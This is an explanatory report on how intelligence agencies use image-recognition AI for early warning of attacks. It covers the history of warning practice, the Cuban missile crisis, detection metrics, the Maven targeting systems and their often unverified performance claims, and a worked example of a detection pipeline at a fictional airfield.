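# AI in intelligence work: image recognition for early warning, its benefits, its risks and the proof it needs

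## What is indications and warning, and why do agencies want machines to help with it?

Indications and warning is the part of intelligence work that watches for signs of a coming hostile act and alerts leaders in time to respond. Much of this work relies on satellites, aircraft and drones that photograph airfields, ports, rail yards and barracks. Analysts compare each picture with what is normal for the place. Intelligence drawn from imagery, maps and other location data is called geospatial intelligence, or GEOINT. In the United States, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) is responsible for it. NGA and the US armed forces now use computer vision, software that finds or labels things in images, to do part of the image analysis.

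*The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) recounts that US officials began to treat warning as a speciality in its own right after Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. In about 1948 the intelligence agencies started to list the steps that the Soviet Union would probably take before a war, and those lists became the basic tool of warning work. The 2013 edition of *Joint Publication 2-0*, the US military's doctrine on intelligence, shortened "indication and warning" to "warning". The older phrase survives in *The Defense Warning Network* (2013), a Department of Defense directive under which the Joint Staff's watch centre provides "indications and warning" to the Secretary of Defense. The directive also requires NGA to supply GEOINT on emerging issues and to report foreign developments that could harm US interests.

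Cynthia Grabo, who wrote the field's most comprehensive handbook during the Cold War, held that a warning does not exist until the policymaker has received it and recognized it as a warning. By her rule, an accurate detection that sits unread in a database is not a warning. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) pairs her rule with a remark by John Bird, a former US national intelligence officer for warning, that a warning which comes too late is "entertainment". A warning that comes too early also does harm, because leaders who prepare and then see nothing happen may ignore the next alert.

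Strategic warning comes weeks or months ahead, while leaders can still negotiate, reinforce a border or move ships. Tactical warning comes hours or minutes ahead, or when the attack is already under way, and leaves time for little except taking shelter and fighting back. People in the field disagree about where to draw the line. A 2017 Pentagon handbook, which Proctor reproduces, puts strategic warning at months to years and tactical warning at hours or less, with "operational" warning in between at days to weeks. Proctor himself would drop fixed periods from the definitions, because an invasion and a new weapons technology develop at very different speeds. A satellite that photographs a garrison once a day can contribute a good deal to strategic warning but almost nothing to tactical warning of a missile strike, for which armed forces rely on ground radars and on satellites that detect the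 heat of a launch.

### How an indicator list works

An indicator is an observable step that an adversary would probably take before acting. An indication is evidence that the step is happening. Analysts compile lists of indicators from what any army must do before it fights, what they know of the particular adversary's doctrine, and what that adversary did last time.

Suppose a fictional country, Norland, might invade its neighbour across a wide river. In peacetime, analysts list what its army could hardly avoid doing first. It would have to bring its pontoon bridges out of the depot, because the defenders would blow up the road bridges. It would need fuel and ammunition near the river, and field hospitals behind the front. It would probably spread its aircraft over several airfields, so that a single strike could not destroy them all, and it would cancel leave and call up reservists. For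 each item, the analysts also record the baseline, which is what the site normally looks like. Norland's brigades leave their barracks every September for exercises, so an empty vehicle park that month would not by itself suggest an invasion.

In February, two vehicle parks are empty. That could be an exercise at an odd time of year. A week later, fuel trucks are gathering at a railhead near the river and the pontoon trucks have left their depot. Then tents appear in the layout of a field hospital. An exercise is now a weaker explanation, because Norland has never taken its pontoons or field hospitals on one. The analysts check intercepted messages and local newspapers for the items that cameras can't record, such as cancelled leave. They still don't know whether anyone has given the order to cross.

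Real lists are much longer, and analysts can never gauge a threat just by counting the items observed. Even a great mobilisation may involve only a small fraction of the items on a full list, and collectors will observe even fewer. Analysts once sorted the items by how long before an attack each should occur, but most later gave that up. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 had moved to the border on 7–8 May and waited there for more than three months. The Soviet army had completed all its preparations against the 1956 Hungarian revolt in a few days.

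### Capability and intention

The force on the Czechoslovak border was able to invade throughout those three months in 1968, but no photograph of it could have settled whether Moscow would give the order. Pictures are mainly evidence of capability, meaning what a force could do. Analysts can use them to judge intention, meaning what the force's leaders plan to do with it, only by inference.

Governments seldom pay for a large and sudden build-up without expecting to use it, so an extraordinary concentration of force is often the best single sign of what they intend. The further the build-up departs from normal, the better the sign. But leaders may also assemble an army to extract a concession and send it home once they get it. An analyst who warned of an attack was then right about the intention even though no attack came, which makes warnings hard to score afterwards. It is also a mistake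 to settle on what an adversary intends and stop watching what it can do, as US commanders did in Korea in November 1950, when they presumed that China would stay out of the war.

### Cuba, 1962

The discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba is the classic case of pictures giving leaders time. A photograph of 29 August 1962 in the National Security Archive's *Photo Gallery* shows no construction at San Cristóbal, in the west of the island. On 19 September, US intelligence agencies concluded in a formal estimate that the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, would not risk placing nuclear weapons in Cuba. On 14 October a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed the San Cristóbal area again. One frame, also held by the Archive, shows a truck convoy approaching a group of medium-range missiles.

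According to NGA's *13 Days Over Cuba*, eight cans of the film reached the photo interpreters of a predecessor agency shortly before ten in the morning on 15 October. The interpreters compared the shapes on the film with measurements from Soviet manuals that the spy Oleg Penkovsky had supplied, and with photographs that attachés had taken at parades in Moscow. President Kennedy learned of the missiles the next morning. He had six days before he told the public and announced a naval quarantine, and eleven before intelligence showed, on 27 October, that five of the missile sites were operational. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles the next day.

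The U-2 flew over the San Cristóbal region because refugees, agents and intercepted signals had all pointed there. Its pictures came late, and *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) attributes the delay largely to politics. Interpreters had found anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba at the end of August, and senior officials feared the uproar that would follow the loss of a plane.

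On 10 September the Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, pressed the CIA to split a planned overflight into four cautious ones. Two would stay over international waters, and two would cross only small parts of central and eastern Cuba. It was also hurricane season, and the CIA cancelled any flight for which forecasters expected more than 25 per cent cloud. Recognisable missile equipment reached the San Cristóbal area on 17–18 September, but nearly a month passed before anyone in Washington knew. Reading the film faster would have saved almost none of that time, because the interpreters found the missiles on the day the film arrived.

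### What cloud, darkness and time do to a picture

Like the U-2's cameras, optical satellites record reflected sunlight, so they can't photograph the ground through cloud and can record little at night. They give the sharpest and most readable pictures, and the best commercial ones can distinguish details about 30 centimetres across.

Thermal infrared sensors record the heat that objects give off, so they work in the dark, unlike sensors for infrared bands closer to visible light, which depend on the sun. They can show that an engine has run recently or that somebody is heating a supposedly empty building. Their images are usually coarser than optical ones, and thick cloud blocks their view too. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and build an image from the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Radar images are grainy, with vehicles appearing as clusters of bright points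 and tall structures seeming to lean over, so both people and software need training to interpret them.

Revisit time, the gap between one look at a place and the next, limits all of these. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in roughly an hour and a half, but because the Earth turns beneath it, a day or several days may pass before it has another good view of the same depot. Cloud lengthens the gap for optical and thermal sensors. If a region is overcast two days in three, a daily pass produces a usable picture about once every three days. Norland's pontoon trucks could reach the river in that time. A drone can watch one spot for hours, but only where it can fly, and its field of view is narrow.

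### More pictures than people

The obvious remedy for long gaps is more satellites, which produce more pictures. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, writes that sensors now generate more imagery in a day than the whole Cold War enterprise processed in a year. Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, gives no source for the comparison and is arguing for faster adoption of computer vision, so it is best taken as a rough idea of scale. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes a "potential tripling" of GEOINT data over five to ten years and more data than human analysts can process. If the data triples, the agency would need three times as many analysts to keep examining the same share of it by hand.

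Most of the imagery would show empty ground. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, NGA's director at the time, compared the task to The Cipher Brief with that of airport cameras that match travellers to their passports. A traveller's face fills about 80 per cent of the frame. The object NGA is looking for fills about 0.02 per cent, and its owner is often trying to hide it.

So the agencies want machines to do the scanning and people to interpret the results. Pierson singles out two jobs for the machines. Change detection compares images of one place over time to find departures from normal, which is how software might notice that Norland's depot had emptied. Object monitoring follows particular vehicles, ships or launchers from image to image. Pierson considers the technology mature and blames institutions for the slow uptake. Whitworth sounded more cautious about warning in particular. NGA had made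 its progress in targeting, through Maven, the US programme that has applied computer vision to military imagery since 2017. It was still trying to carry those methods over to warning, which Whitworth called the "big behemoth problem". The two views are easier to reconcile if targeting and warning are treated as separate tasks, because finding a truck is a narrower job than noticing that something about a region is out of the ordinary.

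### How to score a recognition model

An image-recognition model is a program that has learned from examples which patterns in a picture go with which labels. Most are neural networks, which are long chains of calculation with millions of adjustable numbers. To teach a model to find trucks, people mark the trucks in thousands of pictures, and the training process adjusts the numbers until the model's answers come close to the marks. On a new picture, a typical model then draws a box around each object it detects and attaches a label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of being right only if tests have shown that about nine in ten detections with that score are real.

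Somebody has to choose a threshold, the confidence score above which a detection goes to an analyst. In a hypothetical test, 50 of 1,000 pictures contain pontoon trucks. The testers know which 50, and they count the results at two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (trucks present, model flags the picture) | 40 | 25 |
| Misses (trucks present, no flag) | 10 | 25 |
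| False alarms (no trucks, model flags the picture) | 20 | 2 |
| Correct silences (no trucks, no flag) | 930 | 948 |

Recall is the share of the real objects or events that the system finds. At the lower threshold it is 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. Precision is the share of the system's detections that are real, here 40 out of 60, or 67 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless pictures that the system flags, here 20 out of 950, or about 2 per cent. Even at this low rate, a third of the alarms are false, because harmless pictures far outnumber the others.

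Raising the threshold to 0.9 lifts precision to 93 per cent and cuts the false positive rate to about 0.2 per cent, but recall drops to 50 per cent, so half the truck pictures go unnoticed. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed truck could do and how many hours the analysts can spare for false alarms. These figures are all for recognising trucks. Measuring the accuracy of the warnings would require a similar table for invasions, and few countries invade their neighbours often enough to provide the data.

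## What do intelligence agencies use AI for, and what do they say they gain?

Intelligence agencies now use AI for several jobs, including searching images for trucks and launchers. The jobs differ most in the harm an error can do, from a badly sorted document that wastes an analyst's afternoon to a badly chosen target that kills civilians. Agencies and their suppliers claim large gains for almost all of these uses. Researchers have run controlled tests of how much faster people search images with software's help, but officials and sellers rarely publish the method behind their figures for systems in service, which leaves most of those figures as assertions.

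### From cheap errors to costly ones

Errors do the least harm when agencies use AI to sort material. *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, says AI can speed up sifting that takes days or weeks, though this is an official's assertion. Translation software similarly gives analysts a rough version of foreign-language material, so that linguists can concentrate on what looks important. The main risk is that the software ranks an important message as unimportant, or mistranslates it, and nobody opens it again. An analyst who can't read the original has no way to notice the error. Such errors do little harm as long as somebody returns to the original before acting on it.

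Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can also summarise reports. The US military has them in the Maven Smart System, which shows users the results of Maven's computer vision alongside other intelligence. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, one tool in the system analyses documents that users upload. The description comes from Palantir, which builds the system, so the benefit is the seller's claim. Summaries are risky because they can drop a qualification without any visible sign. For example, "pontoon trucks probably on exercise" can become "pontoon trucks on exercise", which gives the reader no reason to ask what else the trucks might be doing.

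NGA uses AI to search images. Its deputy director, Brett Markham (2026), told a House subcommittee in March that automated tools now do about 30 per cent of "basic analytic work". This is also an official's assertion, and his testimony does not define basic work or explain how it was measured. The volume of imagery makes such tools attractive. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a company that sells satellite imagery, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its pictures. The risk is that nobody will catch what the software misses in pictures that no person opens.

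Alerting gives the software a larger role, since it then determines when a person should look. NGA lists "tip-off and alerts" among the things its AI provides, and in 2024 its director described work for the US command in the Pacific that aims to track "every ship, every day". Officials say alerts bring earlier notice, but they give no figure for how much earlier. An alerting system can leave leaders unprepared if it misses a build-up. False alarms can lead analysts to ignore the system, or a government to mobilise against a threat that isn't there.

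The US military's Maven Smart System uses a computer-vision model to nominate targets, a task in which an error can kill. The model draws a yellow box around a possible target. The user can then select it, compare the aircraft or guns within reach, order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, as Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). That figure does not show how many of the targets were correctly identified.

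Monitoring people is at the high-risk end of the scale because it can do harm even when the software makes no mistakes. A state that records everyone's movements can find its critics as easily as its enemies. The cost of analysts used to limit how many people an agency could watch, but software that follows a launcher from image to image can also follow a car, and following another thousand cars costs little more. Governments usually defend such monitoring as a way to catch attackers before they act, but this too is an official assertion.

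Even a system that rarely makes mistakes can flag far more innocent people than plotters. Suppose that a system screens a city of ten million people for 100 plotters, finds 90 of them, and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. The police would receive the names of 90 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people, with nothing in the output to tell them apart.

This risk surfaced in the United States in 2026, in a contract dispute over whether a supplier may forbid a use that the law allows. The AI company Anthropic had supplied the language model in the Maven Smart System, on terms that restricted its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to CSIS, the Pentagon asked the company to drop those terms and accept "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", and the company challenged the label in court.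 Nothing in CSIS's account suggests that the Pentagon had used the model for mass surveillance of Americans.

### Maven, from drone video to 100,000 users

Maven began with a narrower problem. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it went unreviewed. In April 2017 Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, set up a team under a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, to analyse the footage with AI. At first, people had to annotate drone video frame by frame before software could follow a vehicle across a desert, SpaceNews reported in 2024. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir stepped in soon afterwards.

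The project then moved away from intelligence analysis. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the Army first assigned a military intelligence brigade to it. Cukor wanted to connect intelligence with operations, and found a keener partner in the artillery of the XVIII Airborne Corps, a force that deploys to crises at short notice. Money and technology moved with the project, which set back the intelligence community's plans for them. The move probably helps explain why Maven's methods are more developed for targeting than for warning.

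Since 2022, when the Pentagon divided the work, two products have shared the name Maven. NGA Maven, which the agency runs, detects objects in imagery. The Maven Smart System puts such detections on a map with other intelligence, troop records and supplies. Even specialists confuse the two. Whitworth said in May 2025 that NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025), but CSIS gives what looks like the same figure for the Maven Smart System. By March 2026, Markham put NGA Maven's users at over 30,000. The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon research official at the conference Harper covered.

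Use of the Maven Smart System is still spreading. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make it a "program of record", a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. He also moved its oversight to Stanley's office, which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America. The Marine Corps has told units at every level to give authorised personnel their own accounts from 1 October, and Palantir's contract is capped at nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*.

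Edwards reported in *Cameron Stanley* (2026) that staff also use the system for logistics, readiness and budgeting. So a "user" may be someone who plans fuel deliveries and never looks at what the system detects in images. Although the user counts are good evidence that the military wants the software, they are weak evidence that its image recognition works.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

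The best-known claims about Maven come from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the XVIII Airborne Corps has run since 2020, mostly from Fort Bragg in North Carolina. Soldiers practise every step from finding a possible target to firing at it, while the software's developers sit beside them and make changes. In the first live trial, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite imagery and a Marine missile system hit it, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. By October 2021, participants were scanning 7,200 square kilometres between Virginia and Georgia before bombing practice targets, officials said in C4ISRNet's *Army’s Scarlet Dragon uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets* (2021).

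Several striking figures about speed and staffing have followed, some from the exercises and some about Maven in general.

| Claim | Who made it | What kind of evidence it is |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a target to the firing unit took 743 minutes in 2020 and under one minute by 2024 | Brigadier General John Cogbill of the corps, in Army Times | Official's assertion |
| About 20 people matched a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000 | Probasco, later Whitworth | Researcher's account, without test data |
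| One targeting cell went from hours to minutes, from sensing to engagement | Whitworth, in Breaking Defense | Official's assertion about one exercise |
| NGA Maven cut the time to detect an object by up to 80 per cent "in some cases" | Military commands, through Markham | Users' own reports, relayed by an official |
| Language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision | Unnamed NGA official, in a book that CSIS cites | Official's assertion |

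Cogbill did not explain how he got the figure of 743 minutes, though presumably somebody timed the trial. The figure also covers only what he called the "digital target pass", in which one unit's system sends target data to another's. Much of the saving may have come from connecting computers that could not exchange data before, which would not make the coordinates any more accurate.

The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 appears in a study by Probasco and her colleagues, who interviewed people involved with the system between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. They worked under an agreement with the corps, which shared data with them. They cite no source for the comparison and don't explain whether the small cell matched the large one in speed, number of targets or accuracy. The Maven project hired a contractor, MORSE, to test the software continuously, but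 the study includes none of the results. Probasco considers details of a system still in use unfit for publication.

The conditions also differed. The 2003 cell worked during the invasion of Iraq, against an enemy with good reason to hide, while the corps was firing at practice targets. Whitworth repeated the comparison in 2025, and CSIS later called it the most striking public measure of the system's productivity, but neither added another measurement.

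Scarlet Dragon was not designed as a controlled test. In the Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a warrant officer said approvingly that the December 2025 round was "not an exercise with defined timelines or deliverables." That gives developers useful freedom to try things, but it makes results hard to compare from year to year.

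Army leaders also want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. This figure is a goal, although it often appears alongside the results. If 20 people split the work evenly, with one person making each decision, each would have 72 seconds per target.

### What NGA plans to do next

NGA wants similar savings in its slower work of monitoring the world. Its director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp (2026), told Congress in April that the agency expects its data to triple by fiscal year 2032. In May she promised a framework for NGA's use of AI, a "blueprint for becoming an AI first organization" that would also cover governance. She said the agency would make it available "very soon", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). In early December there was still no public sign of it.

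Under a group of contracts called Luno, NGA buys images and finished analysis from companies, including ship detection and continuous change detection for disaster relief. In a notice to industry, NGA (2026) listed what it intends to buy next. One planned contract, Grand Canyon, would pay for developing, testing and fielding AI models. Another, Hatteras, would let outside companies write additions to the tools analysts use to combine intelligence. A broader call for proposals, due in fiscal 2027, is meant to speed a move to "autonomous, predictive" GEOINT. NGA does not plan to build the largest models itself; Markham said it had neither the time nor the expertise. The agency has invited companies to put their computer-vision models through a 90-day accreditation process.

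All these models need labelled examples. Maven relied for years on contractors to label images. In 2023 NGA launched ASPEN, which puts AI tools into analysts' daily work and has them label images as they go. ASPEN is also closer to early warning than Maven. Its manager told SpaceNews that the aim was to anticipate an adversary's actions by learning normal patterns and picking out "anomalous and escalating indicators". Experienced analysts' labels should be better than contractors', but analysts mostly mark what they already know to look for, so a model trained on their labels may be weakest at spotting unfamiliar preparations. NGA still uses contractors too, and two of them, Enabled Intelligence and Seekr, teamed up in August 2026 to expand labelling for the agency, as Edwards reported in *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA* (2026).

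The agency's main stated aim is to cut some analysis from hours to minutes. Markham described this aim in a May 2026 speech, reported in SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. He also warned against expecting too much, saying "I wish that were true" of some people's belief that NGA can already watch everything all the time.

How much the saving would help depends on how often the agency gets usable pictures. Suppose one satellite photographs Norland's pontoon depot every 24 hours. If the trucks leave at a random moment, the next picture comes 12 hours later on average. If processing and analysis take six hours, NGA learns of the departure after about 18 hours. Cutting the six hours to ten minutes would reduce the average delay to just over 12 hours, or by about a third. With a satellite overhead every hour, the same cut would reduce it from six and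 a half hours to 40 minutes. Faster analysis therefore matters most to an agency that already has frequent pictures. It would make little difference in a cloudy week to an agency that relies on optical satellites.

### China and Israel, seen from outside

Pierson supports her case for faster adoption with examples from two other countries. She writes that China has spread computer vision widely through its armed forces and security services, beyond elite units and trials, to watch borders, shipping and infrastructure and for internal security. In the South China Sea, she writes, automated systems combine satellite images with coastal sensors and the position signals that ships broadcast. They learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it, such as a loitering vessel or new construction on a disputed reef. She argues that the advantage comes from watching constantly, even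 if the software misidentifies some ships, and that China fields systems faster because it does less testing and legal review.

Israel covers a much smaller area and has few analysts for the amount of data it collects. Pierson writes that its forces use software to scan incoming images first and to track vehicles, buildings and individual people over time. Analysts then check what the software has picked out, such as movement near a known site. She acknowledges that the speed of this process has brought controversy over accountability and harm to civilians. Most of her Israeli examples concern targeting in a war already under way rather than warning. Hamas surprised Israel on 7 October 2023 despite the country's heavy investment in surveillance.

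Almost all of this comes from open reporting. For China, Pierson cites congressional testimony from a think tank, a report by the security company Recorded Future and a newsletter, among other public sources. For Israel, she mainly cites journalism from Bloomberg, Reuters, NPR and the Guardian. One footnote to a statement about Israeli operations cites NGA's guide to its own capabilities. The passage on the South China Sea, the most specific part of her account of China, has no footnote.

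Pierson, a former NGA official, asserts that China gains time from these systems. She published no detection or false alarm rates for either country, and no case in which a Chinese system gave commanders a warning they would otherwise have missed, though she may know more than she is free to publish. Her claim is plausible because the same methods are available to everyone, but it is much easier for outsiders to see that China has installed the systems than to see how well they work.

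## How does an image-recognition system turn pictures into an alert?

A detector that draws boxes around aircraft is only one part of a warning system. Other software has to prepare the picture first, and somebody has to compare the number of boxes with the usual number for that place before it means much. Suppose the fictional Norland has an airfield for large aircraft 100 kilometres behind its border, and a satellite photographs it every morning. The airfield usually holds about 12 aircraft, but today it holds 24. An error at any step between the camera and the analyst could cause the extra aircraft to be missed, or make it look as if there were extra aircraft when there were none.

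### Collecting and correcting the picture

Satellites that photograph a place more often usually capture less detail. Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues, in *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity*, list the sources that a US research programme combined to search for construction sites. The last column of the table shows how a 30-metre-long aircraft would appear in each.

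| Source | Size of one pixel on the ground | Typical gap between pictures | Length of the aircraft in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 | 30 m | 15 days | 1 |
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | 5–10 days | 3 |
| Planet | 3–5 m | 1 day | 6–10 |
| WorldView-3 | 0.3 m | 1–6 months | 100 |

An aircraft that appears as one pixel looks the same as a shed. With six to ten pixels, software can often tell that it is an aircraft, and with 100 an analyst can usually name the type. The company Planet sells a real version of the Norland example. Planet's *Aircraft Detection* describes a service that counts parked aircraft on airfields around the world almost daily. The service counts only aircraft at least 25 metres long or wide, which leaves out most fighters, since even a large one such as the Russian Su-27 is about 22 metres long.

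The raw picture is distorted because the camera was tilted and the ground isn't flat. Software stretches the picture to fit a map, so that each pixel has a latitude and longitude. Haze and a low sun change how the same concrete looks from one day to the next, so the software also corrects the brightness by estimating how much light the ground itself reflected. If the pictures come from several satellites, another step adjusts their colours and pixel sizes to make them comparable. IARPA's *SMART* programme page calls the result a "virtual constellation". Finally, the software marks cloud as missing data, so that an airfield hidden by cloud isn't recorded as having no aircraft.

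If two pictures are poorly aligned, the later steps can fail. Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues (2026), in *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain*, tested software that matches ships between two passes of a small satellite. Position errors in one pair of pictures of Port Said, in Egypt, led the software to miscalculate which area the two pictures shared. It made no correct matches for that pair until the researchers removed the shared-area calculation.

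### Cutting, detecting and merging

A picture that covers 12 kilometres at 50 centimetres per pixel is 24,000 pixels wide. Many detectors take inputs only 1,000 or 2,000 pixels wide, because larger ones need too much memory. Shrinking the whole picture to 1,024 pixels would reduce the 30-metre aircraft from 60 pixels to fewer than three. So software cuts the picture into tiles and runs the detector on each one. The tiles overlap, so that an aircraft cut in half at the edge of one tile appears whole in the next. If the tiles are 1,024 pixels wide and overlap by 30 per cent, this picture needs more than 1,100 tiles.

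Cutting a picture into tiles and running the detector on each one isn't always the best choice. In *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?*, Becker, Bayer and colleagues (2026) found that on drone photographs about 1,360 pixels wide, enlarging the whole picture worked better than tiling it and merging the results in the usual way. On aerial images several thousand pixels wide, their graphics processor didn't have enough memory to train a detector on whole pictures at full detail. On those images, tiling with an improved merging method beat the best whole-picture result for every detector they tried.

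The first layers of the neural network respond to small patterns in each tile, such as an edge between light and dark. Deeper layers combine these into larger patterns, such as a wing joined to a fuselage. For each position on a fine grid, the network then outputs a box and a confidence score for each kind of object. One tile can yield thousands of candidate boxes, but nearly all have scores close to zero, and the threshold removes them.

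Developers may set different thresholds at different stages. *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (2026) describes a building counter that first scans the whole picture and examines enlarged tiles only if it finds at least 40 buildings with scores of 0.5 or more. It then accepts boxes that score at least 0.4 in the whole picture or 0.3 in the tiles. The researchers chose these settings by trial, after finding that tiling every picture improved the counts in dense neighbourhoods but worsened them in sparse ones. Settings that work for a city may therefore not work for an airfield.

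Several boxes usually remain on the same aircraft. The standard remedy, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any other that overlaps it too much. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the limit is often 0.5. Becker and colleagues illustrate how this fails at the edge of a tile. In their example, a box around part of an object overlaps the box around the whole by only 0.41, so both are kept and the object is counted twice. Their method gives less weight to results near tile edges and combines the evidence from all tiles before choosing boxes.

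Merging too readily causes the opposite error. An early setting of their method reduced recall by 20 to 25 points on objects crowded against others of the same kind, as aircraft are when parked wingtip to wingtip. Either error would change the aircraft count at Norland's airfield even if no aircraft had moved.

### How the detector learns what an aircraft looks like

Developers rarely train a detector from scratch. Becker and colleagues started with networks that others had trained on everyday photographs. These networks already responded to edges and simple shapes, and the team trained them further on aerial images.

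In each round of training, the network processes a small batch of labelled pictures. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's boxes are from the ones people drew and its scores from the right labels. For each of the network's millions of adjustable numbers, the training software calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts every number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Becker and colleagues ran through their training pictures 60 or 100 times, depending on the dataset. They kept other pictures back for testing, because a network can do well on familiar pictures by memorising them.

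The labels limit what the detector can do. If an annotator overlooks an aircraft, it counts as background in training, and the network becomes more likely to ignore similar aircraft. Labels also have to be as specific as the distinctions users need to make. Pierson notes that an analyst often needs to know only that something is a tank, while a targeting officer may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90. Those finer labels go out of date as the adversary modifies its equipment.

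Negative examples, which are pictures that don't contain the target object, teach the network what not to flag. The most useful ones contain look-alikes. *Mining and Tailings Dam Detection In Satellite Imagery Using Deep Learning* (2020) describes a search of 237,000 square kilometres of Brazil that found every visible mine, along with many places that were not mines. The researchers corrected the maps by hand, but because the false detections occurred in a few specific situations, they could instead have added them to the training data as negative examples and retrained the network.

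Military examples are harder to collect. *MilChat* (Köksal and Alatan, 2025) describes a model that recognises missile sites. Its examples of these sites came from a public list of air-defence sites compiled by satellite-imagery enthusiasts. After an expert checked the pictures, 318 images of 129 sites remained. The negative examples were pictures of random points in and around the world's cities. Many of the missile sites are in remote country, so a model could do well on such a test partly by telling remote places from towns. Using isolated quarries and waterworks as negative examples would make the test harder.

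### Is 24 aircraft unusual?

Once the system has counted the aircraft, it compares the total with the site's baseline. A simple method is a Poisson model, which describes how a count varies when things come and go independently at a steady average rate. If the average is 12, the probability of counting exactly k aircraft is e⁻¹² × 12ᵏ / k!, where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. The probability of counting 24 or more is the sum of the probabilities for 24, 25, 26 and so on, which is about 0.0015. A count that high should occur about once in 680 passes, or once in 22 months of daily pictures. An agency that watched a hundred such airfields would get one about every week by chance.

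The figure 0.0015 is the probability of such a count if nothing at the airfield has changed. It is not the probability that nothing has changed, and it doesn't measure the probability of an attack.

The model also assumes that each aircraft moves independently, but military aircraft seldom do. If Norland's aircraft always travel in groups of four, an ordinary morning has three groups on average, and today has six. The chance of six or more groups is about 8 per cent, or one morning in 12, so changing this one assumption makes the same 24 aircraft fairly routine rather than remarkable.

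Norland's September exercises bring in extra aircraft, so the baseline should depend on the season. A storm at another base can divert a squadron to the airfield for a night, and cloud or hangars can hide aircraft that were there all along. If engineers install a better detector, the count may rise because the old one had been missing aircraft. The system could avoid the Poisson model by checking how often the airfield has held 24 aircraft, but two years of daily pictures would contain only about one such morning even if the model were right.

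An unusual reading may have a harmless cause. *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity* (2025) describes a search of orbital data, rather than images, for signs before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. One small group of satellites stood out because its orbits changed very rapidly just before the invasion. The researchers traced the anomaly mainly to a student satellite from a university in Samara. It had been circling the Earth faster and faster, as satellites do when air drag lowers their orbits, so it may have been falling out of orbit.

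### The alert, the second look and the analyst

Norland's 24 aircraft exceed the agency's limit, so the system sends an alert. A useful alert gives the place and time, the count, the usual range and small crops of the picture with the boxes drawn in. It may also trigger a request for another satellite to look, which intelligence agencies call tipping and cueing. A satellite with three-metre pixels can cover every airfield in Norland each day, but showing what kind of aircraft have arrived takes one with 30-centimetre pixels, pointed at the right airfield. If cloud is on the way, the system can request a radar image. A satellite that photographs this airfield may miss something else.

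The sharper picture goes to an analyst. Suppose she finds that one of the 24 boxes surrounds a fuel truck and another is a duplicate from the edge of a tile, which leaves 22 aircraft. Under the Poisson model, a count of 22 or more should occur about once in 165 passes, so the two errors made the count look four times as rare as it was. She also sees that ten of the aircraft are tankers, which Norland has never kept here before. This may matter more than the count, but it was not in the alert because the software only counted aircraft. She then checks whether Norland has announced an exercise and whether other indicators have appeared. Her two corrections should go back into the training data.

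### Detection, change detection and tracking

The system described so far looks for aircraft in one picture at a time and compares the counts. Change detection compares the pictures themselves. Tracking tries to establish whether an object in one picture is the same one seen in an earlier picture.

The simplest form of change detection compares each pixel with the same pixel in an earlier picture. It needs no labels, but it flags any difference, including shadows and sun glint on water. If the two pictures are slightly misaligned, every building edge shows up as a change.

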